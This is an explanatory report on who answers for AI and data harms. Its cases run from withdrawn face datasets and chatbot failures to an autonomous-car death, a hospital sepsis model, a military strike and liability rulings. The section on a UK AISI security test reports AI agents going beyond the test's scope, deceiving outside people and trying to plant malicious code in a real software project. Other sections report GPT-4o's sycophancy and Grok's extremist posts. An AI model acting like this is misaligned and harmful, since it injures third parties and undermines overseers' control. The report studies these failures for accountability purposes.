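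### Withdrawn datasets that researchers still use

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found similar problems in research on face and person recognition. They studied MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset of faces, and DukeMTMC, video recorded on the campus of Duke University. The creators took both down in April 2019 after criticism of how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

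Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative of it. In papers published in 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC and its derivatives. The full totals must be higher, because the researchers read only a sample and could not find every derivative. The same three researchers counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its withdrawal in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*.

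Most of this use involved derivatives. MS-Celeb-1M was still available on two file-sharing and archive sites, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it. The original Duke videos were gone, but two derived datasets still contained images from them.

The creators also left users without clear instructions. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken its dataset down "because the research challenge is over". A creator of the Duke dataset apologised and admitted breaking research ethics rules, but not through any official channel. When Microsoft's website closed, the licence that prohibited redistribution disappeared with it. Only three of 21 repositories with trained models had repeated the earlier restriction to non-commercial research.

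*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. The newer count came from searching for the dataset's name in a search engine, which would miss projects that used a derivative under another name. Some of the drop may be real, but this method cannot show how much.

In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan notes that creators had withdrawn prominent datasets without any way to notify the people who had downloaded them. A maintainer may promise in a datasheet to announce obsolete versions, but the announcements are unlikely to reach users if the maintainer does not know who they are. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset and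 recommended that the sites hosting datasets link each one to a responsible contact.

Peng and colleagues want creators, conference committees, users and the wider research community to share responsibility for a dataset after its release. Each group can do something useful, but shared responsibility alone would bring back the problem of many hands. In a post, Narayanan proposes more specifically that a planned US body for sharing research data act as steward of the datasets it hosts, with a channel between creators and users and extra checks on anyone who publishes a derivative. A host that records downloads can at least warn the people who downloaded a dataset, which a conference committee cannot do.

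Peng and colleagues cite Crawford and Paglen, who worry that deleting a dataset prevents anyone from studying the systems trained on it. A steward could also help address this concern by withdrawing the dataset from general use and keeping a copy for auditors.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

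| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The company sees that the model is behaving badly and changes its system prompt (its standing instructions) late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI traces this to a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

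The update passed its tests. It scored well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

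On a responsibility chart, the testers would have been marked C (consulted), because they could and did warn but could not stop the release. The row for measuring sycophancy would have been blank. OpenAI's researchers worked on related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had made their work part of the launch process.

OpenAI then changed its rules. Hallucination, deception and personality problems can now block a launch, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. The company also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to test for sycophancy. These changes address the gap, but OpenAI did not specify who gives the approval or whether a worried tester can appeal. Its Preparedness Framework does not answer these questions, because it covers catastrophic risks.

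The decision to launch is easier to criticise in hindsight. A few expert testers had vague doubts, while OpenAI had positive results from real users. If every such doubt could stop an update, the company might release very few. The new rule is a sensible compromise because it makes the approver weigh the testers' doubts without giving each tester a veto.

OpenAI also recovered quickly because staff were watching the model after release and someone had the authority to withdraw it. The model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so restoring the old version changed it for everyone. Runway could not have done this with Stable Diffusion.

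### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

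xAI therefore had a rule, but an employee could get round it. Neowin noted that the company did not disclose who had made the change. Nor did it explain who controlled access to the prompt, which is more useful to know, because that person could have made the review impossible to skip. xAI had already had a similar warning. In February, as The Decoder reports, it blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier change to the prompt.

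The company promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a 7 July update to code "upstream" of the bot caused the problem. xAI said that the update was active for 16 hours and that old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by other users. The company removed that code, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

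This casts doubt on the May remedies. xAI blamed a line that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but the software developer Simon Willison found that the line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was publishing the prompts by hand, so outsiders could not have objected to a line they could not see. Sixteen hours is also a long response time for a round-the-clock team. It is unclear from xAI's explanation whether the team did not yet exist, failed to notice, or noticed but had no authority to switch the bot off.

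A deliberate decision may have been part of the cause. PolitiFact reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This instruction and faulty code could both have contributed, but xAI blamed the faulty code, which is easier to present as an accident.

In July 2026, users discovered that running xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, in a folder could upload the whole folder to the company's cloud storage. One user saw it upload his password manager's database and private documents. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports that xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code, and that Musk promised to delete all the data. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool did this. Outsiders can now read the code, but they can't learn from it who approved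 the uploads or whether xAI has deleted the files.

### Different causes need different remedies

In several of these cases, somebody held part of the task, and appointing one more owner would not have been enough.

| Case | Main problem with ownership | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | The filter had an owner, but nobody had to warn people with old copies | LAION checks links against lists of known images and asks users for their affiliation |
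| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway had stopped maintaining the model | Runway deleted its page, and nobody took charge of the copies |
| MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC | The creators withdrew without giving clear instructions | Nobody took over, although researchers have proposed stewards |
| GPT-4o update | Testers could not stop the launch, and no launch test measured sycophancy | Behaviour problems can block a launch |
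| Grok, May 2025 | Someone bypassed the review | xAI promised published prompts, stricter checks and constant monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear from xAI's account | xAI removed the old code |

A missing task is the easiest problem to fix, and OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy soon after the rollback. An owner without power needs a say in the decision, which slows the company somewhat. An owner who has left is the hardest to replace, because by then nobody may be able to reach the copies. The developer should appoint a successor before release, while it can still make publication depend on it. An open release could name an organisation that will take over if the developer stops maintaining the model, and give a date when support ends. That would not recall any copies, but users would know when to stop relying on the model and whom to ask.

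### Accounts that companies write about themselves

A company's own account is good evidence of dates, technical changes and promises, and fairly good evidence of facts that embarrass the company, such as OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts. Explanations that shift blame deserve more suspicion. xAI's claim that an employee evaded review may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it.

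The available detail also depends on what a company chooses to disclose. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had called OpenAI's first account of the update "relatively thin", and compared the much more detailed second account, published later the same week, to a good report on a service outage. Even the second account attributes the launch to "we", so a reader cannot tell whether one executive overruled the testers or a group drifted into the decision.

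Outside records help a great deal in checking what went wrong. Grok's published prompts let Willison find the missing line, and LAION's count broadly agrees with Stanford's earlier count of 1,008 live links. A company's promise to change needs the same kind of check, because the May announcement about Grok would have seemed to solve the problem completely until July.

Published cases also over-represent failures that somebody noticed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and flattery is easy to spot in a conversation. If a routine update made the hiring tool rank older applicants slightly lower, each retailer would see an ordinary shortlist and nobody would write a report. Open datasets may also look worse than closed ones simply because more people can inspect them. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because anyone could download it, whereas developers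 of closed models rarely let outsiders search their training data.

Published cases also leave out warnings that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. An auditor deciding how much weight to give testers' doubts would need to know how often testers had the same doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

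## Failures in testing, deployment and monitoring

Much of what outsiders know about the chatbot updates comes from the companies that made them. Failures in testing or use sometimes cause enough harm that an outside body investigates. The evidence on these later stages includes a US accident inquiry, university researchers' studies of a hospital model, two organisations' accounts of a test that went wrong, and press reports about a missile strike that the Pentagon has yet to explain.

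### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not decide who is legally liable, published the official account. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. Most of the contributing factors it lists concern Uber's management.

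KQED, citing the board's preliminary findings, reported that the car's sensors picked up Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software relabelled her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

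Emergency braking might still have saved her. Volvo had built its own braking system into the car, but Uber turned it off whenever Uber's computer was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided a collision in 17 of them. Uber's software could also brake hard, but engineers had programmed it to wait one second first, so that false alarms would not make the car stop abruptly. During that second it did not warn the operator, Vasquez, even though Uber was relying on her to handle emergencies.

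Other decisions made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager to assess risks. The engineers could defend the one-second delay and the managers the smaller crew, but nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these choices. Uber seems to have noticed the gap, because the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists the company's representative on the inquiry as the unit's head of system safety.

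The NTSB also criticised the Arizona Department of Transportation for weak oversight. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without first submitting a plan for managing the risks. Developers could send the federal road safety agency an assessment of their own safety, but did not have to. In a letter to that agency, the NTSB (2019) recommended making these assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads.

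After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay, all of which it could have done beforehand.

### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system. A moral crumple zone arises when people attribute responsibility for an outcome to somebody who had limited control over the system's behaviour. EPIC, a network of ethnographers, summarises the effect as protecting the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen without anyone intending it, because an operator who was present is easier to identify than the engineers who set a delay months earlier.

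The criminal case fits this description. In March 2019 a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for charging Uber. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She is the only person a court punished for Herzberg's death.

But Vasquez had more control than the concept implies. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tempe police found that she had been streaming a television show, although her lawyers said that she was only listening to it. An operator's main job is to watch the road, and it is reasonable to hold her responsible for failing to do it.

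The concept applies better to how people divided the blame. Psychologists had known for decades that people stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and faulted Uber for lacking adequate ways to counter it. Uber could have predicted that a lone operator would get tired or bored, and planned for it with a second crew member or an alarm that sounds when the operator looks down. Vasquez could not have made either change. On a responsibility chart, she would have been listed as responsible for watching the road, but no one would have been listed as accountable for making sure that one person could do it.

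Uber also faced financial consequences, but only the operator was punished criminally. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and it sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning to investigators to look beyond the operator, as the NTSB did.

### The sepsis model that hospitals did not test

Nobody was prosecuted over the Epic Sepsis Model, and its failures were harder to see. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals and also offers them a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and can alert staff. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes the model's successor as in use at hundreds of hospitals.

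In 2021 Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, they found:

| Result | Hospital stays |
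|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert for a patient with sepsis | 843 (33% of sepsis cases) |
| Model missed the sepsis | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Model raised an alert for any patient | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Alert was for a patient without sepsis | 6,128 (88% of alerts) |
| Model caught sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

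Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and they would have learned something new from the model in only a small share of cases.

Researchers often summarise such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, while Epic's own documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the AUC rose to 0.80 when Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began. A model can get a high AUC this way by giving high scores to patients whom doctors are already treating, which is of little use at the bedside.

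Later tests showed that the model's performance depends heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures could therefore have been accurate for the hospitals where it developed the model and still have been of little use to a new customer.

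The vendor and the hospitals seem to have had different ideas of who should test the model on each hospital's patients. Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had left out the analysis and tuning a hospital must do before using the model, which would make local testing the customer's task. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation* reports that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and the 2023 survey of US hospitals suggests that many skip this step for predictive models in general. Some may have assumed that Epic had already done it. Epic could have made sure hospitals did the testing by keeping alerts off until a hospital sent in its results.

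*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the arrival of Covid-19 changed the mix of patients at Michigan, and the model began to raise spurious alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee took the model out of use in April 2020. A committee is not one accountable owner, but this one was watching the model after launch and had the authority to stop it. Other hospitals may have had nobody counting the alerts.

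Since then, Epic has released a second version and, according to a 2022 report by the health news site STAT, begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* tested version 2 on 227,091 stays at four large US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, although studies define and time sepsis differently, which makes direct comparisons unreliable. The study also found many false alarms and large differences between institutions, and it recommends that each hospital test the model locally. A hospital therefore still has to appoint someone to run that test. In the EU, by contrast, the provider of a high-risk system will have a legal duty to collect data on how it performs after sale.

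### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could hack into simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents acted against people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. AISI found no resulting harm.

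AISI decided most of the test's settings. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it wanted to test the models at their most capable, so it deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also describes the internet access as deliberate, and adds that it was standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

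AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it was too slow to revisit this judgement as models improved. It had evidently assigned the original decision to someone, but no rule required that person to review it when a more capable model arrived. AISI also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not finish the task without going beyond its scope. The instructions did not forbid the agents from using the internet to deceive people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

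Nobody was watching the runs specifically for such behaviour. The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI staff with the authority to stop the test terminated every run within an hour of the alert. Until then, the last safeguard was the project's human maintainer, who had no part in the test and refused the code.

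AISI also took on the task of telling those affected. Before publishing its report on 4 August, it notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users the agent had contacted. AISI says it also contacted other affected parties. This was easier than warning people who had downloaded a faulty dataset, because most of the activity took place on GitHub, which could reach its own users.

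Anthropic's part in the arrangement was less visible. Its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe evaluation. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more specific, calling the incidents partly a failure of operational security and conceding that the company's earlier security work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic was also dealing with three other cases in which its models had reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's test environment.

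Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and check the block before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that someone could solve the task as intended, tell the model what it may not do, and monitor each run live. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should end the run and alert a human. The list gives Anthropic a way to check that a tester has covered each practice, which neither party seems to have had before. It does not specify whether the tester must tell Anthropic when a model goes out of bounds, though a lab would want to know if its model had attacked someone.

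UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in response. In October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its work. Staff must now justify each decision to give a model internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That makes the tester responsible for containment, which seems right, since only the tester controls the connection. The developer is still responsible for how its model behaves.

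Both organisations investigated themselves, but according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the labs as developers and AISI among the deployers. AISI was a safety tester, which most people would not think of as a deployer, but it connected the model to the outside world.

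### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Reporters have linked the strike to Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system that helps the US military choose targets.

The US military has published almost nothing about the cause of the strike on a school in Iran. An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, quote a Pentagon official saying in July that it was still going on. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold the findings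 until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still released no findings by 26 November, after the elections, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

This leaves the main questions open:

| Question | Official statements | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missiles hit the school? | A UN fact-finding mission concluded that they were American. President Trump said "I don't think it was us". | Reuters reported in March that an early internal US inquiry pointed to US forces. |
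| How many people died? | The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian officials say more than 175. | Figures mostly repeat the official ones. |
| Why was the school a target? | A US admiral told Congress that the school was on an active missile base. | Sources told Reuters and Bloomberg that the military had relied on outdated records. |
| What did AI contribute? | The Pentagon has published no finding. | Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended the site and that some staff trusted it too much. |
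| Who approved the strike? | The Pentagon has published no finding. | David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. |

The press reports rely on unnamed sources, and Palantir disputes part of them. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the company says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Still, the reports agree on enough to suggest where responsibility may have lapsed. According to Bloomberg's sources, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. If so, the data was wrong before any software used it, and the person who should have updated the record matters as much as the officer who approved the strike.

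Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and other decisions about their team. Such decisions can leave a task without an owner even if nobody chose to drop it. Meanwhile, Maven had shortened work on target lists from hours to minutes. A faster process leaves less time to notice that a building is a school, so it needs more checking by specialists, but by Bloomberg's account it received less.

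The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). It is plausible that he did not know, since the company supplied its model to the military through another firm's system. But this means that the lab cannot answer for this use, and only the military has the records that could show whether Claude played a role and what it was.

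Even if a person did approve the strike, it is unclear what that person could have checked. An officer with a few minutes and a list of sites already labelled as military would, much like Vasquez, have formal control but little chance of catching the error. If the inquiry names only that officer, the officer will become a moral crumple zone. The inquiry could avoid this by also tracing who kept the records and who decided that the specialists were not needed.

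### Who could see the fault and who could stop it

| Case | Who could see the fault | Who could stop it | Who took the blame | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Engineers who set the braking rules, and supervisors with camera footage | The operator in the last seconds, or managers at any time before | The operator in court, and also Uber and Arizona in the inquiry | Official inquiry and criminal case |
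| Sepsis model | Hospitals with their own patient records and analysts | Each hospital | Mostly Epic, in public criticism | Independent studies |
| AISI test | AISI, from its transcripts | AISI, or the software's maintainer for the code alone | AISI and Anthropic each accepted some | Their own accounts |
| Minab | Reportedly, whoever kept the target records | Whoever approved the strike | Nobody, in any published US finding | UN mission and press reports |

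In the first three cases, an organisation already had the information that would have revealed the problem, but nobody had the job of looking at it in time. Uber had the footage of its operators, the hospitals had the outcomes of their patients, and AISI had the transcripts of its runs. Press reports suggest something similar about Minab, where public pages identified the building as a school. Collecting more data would not have helped much in any of these cases, so an organisation that wants to avoid the same failure should first ask who reads the data it has.

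The people who could have stopped the system and the people who were blamed overlap only partly. Vasquez could act only in the last few seconds before the crash, yet she was the only person convicted over it. In the sepsis case, the vendor received most of the blame, although each hospital could have turned the alerts off. Blame seems to depend on how visible a party is and on the kind of harm, since the road death led to a criminal case against a named defendant, while the thousands of useless sepsis alerts led to a journal article.

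Who controls an investigation also affects whether and when its findings become public. Uber could not decide when the NTSB would publish, and Epic could not stop a customer's researchers from checking its model. AISI controlled its own findings and could have waited longer, but it published an account within a week of the discovery. The Pentagon also controls its own findings and had published nothing after nearly nine months. A fixed publication deadline would not have changed what AISI did, but it would have mattered a great deal to the families in Minab.

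Inquiries also leave out owners who caught a problem themselves. When Michigan's committee turned off a malfunctioning model in 2020, the only record was a short article.

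## Court rulings on who answers for AI harm

The Uber inquiry described what went wrong but did not decide who was legally liable. Courts decide liability, often years after the harm and only for the parties that plaintiffs choose to sue. In recent cases about a chatbot, a hiring tool and a driver-assistance system, each defendant argued that someone or something else was responsible.

### An airline and its chatbot

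Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot wrote that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy.

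In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

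The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court, so the ruling has little weight as a precedent. The ruling also does not settle who at Air Canada was responsible for keeping the chatbot's answers consistent with the policy page. An employee had admitted a year earlier that the chatbot used "misleading words" and had noted the fault so it could be corrected.

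### Is a hiring vendor the employers' agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday argued that US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors.

Judge Rita Lin partly disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject applicants or move them forward. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination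 but kept those of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others.

She also tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does so. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not covered either, nobody would be liable. Under her ruling, employers who delegate hiring are still responsible for it, and the vendor can be sued too.

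The agency theory is weakest on the question of control. An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Judge Lin relied on the lack of tight control, reasoning that suing employers alone might not be enough to control the vendor's conduct. A vendor could therefore call itself an independent contractor. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) answers that the right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule a recommendation. This is a good legal answer, but a small retailer might have all four powers without knowing when to use them.

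In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over forty to join the case as a nationwide collective action. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The judge let those claims continue, and the case log in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that Workday must also face claims under California law.

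According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the latest step came on 10 November 2026, when Workday asked the judge to refuse the applicants' request for a class action and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each customer enables and configures the disputed features. It argues that each employer's recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so the court could judge agency only job by job. It adds that the applicants' data does not include age, and that their own statements describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

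Most applications fail at any employer, so similar stories from both groups cannot show whether the software ranked older people lower. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the applicants than this comparison. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No ruling so far has found that Workday's software discriminated, and the 2024 order only assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage.

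### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that his phone had distracted him. He settled separately before a federal jury in Miami decided the case against Tesla (Fortune, 2025).

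In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car had no defect, that the company had given drivers extensive warnings and that McGee alone caused the crash. The instructions did warn against using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, according to a post from Marquette University Law School. The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The awards below come from Exlitem, a legal news site, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

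| Award | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla. The jury did not divide the punitive damages, which punish Tesla's own conduct. Tesla therefore owes by far the most, although it bears only a third of the fault.

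Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensation, about $43 million. The court could also strike them out entirely. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) supports that outcome and stresses that the driver bore most of the fault. But a company can be a minor cause of a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, so the driver's 67% share of the fault does not rule out punitive damages.

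Unlike the Uber prosecution, this case did not leave the driver to absorb all the blame as a moral crumple zone, even though he had a brake pedal and had ignored the instructions. The case matters to vendors because Tesla's written warning did not shift all the fault to the user. If the hiring tool's instructions limited it to office jobs but its menu let the retailer choose "shop assistant", a jury might think the vendor should have removed that option.

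### California's ban on one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred the kind of argument that Air Canada made to Rivers. Civil defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. In the hiring case, this rule would cover the lab, the vendor and the retailer. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law as a simple guardrail that will still work as the technology changes.

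AB 316, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, leaves other defences in place. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because it still allows Workday's argument that employers are to blame and Tesla's argument that a driver is. The foreseeability defence also leaves room for Matthias's responsibility gap, because a company that is barred from arguing that its machine acted alone may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the machine did.

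### Liability for the whole damage in the EU

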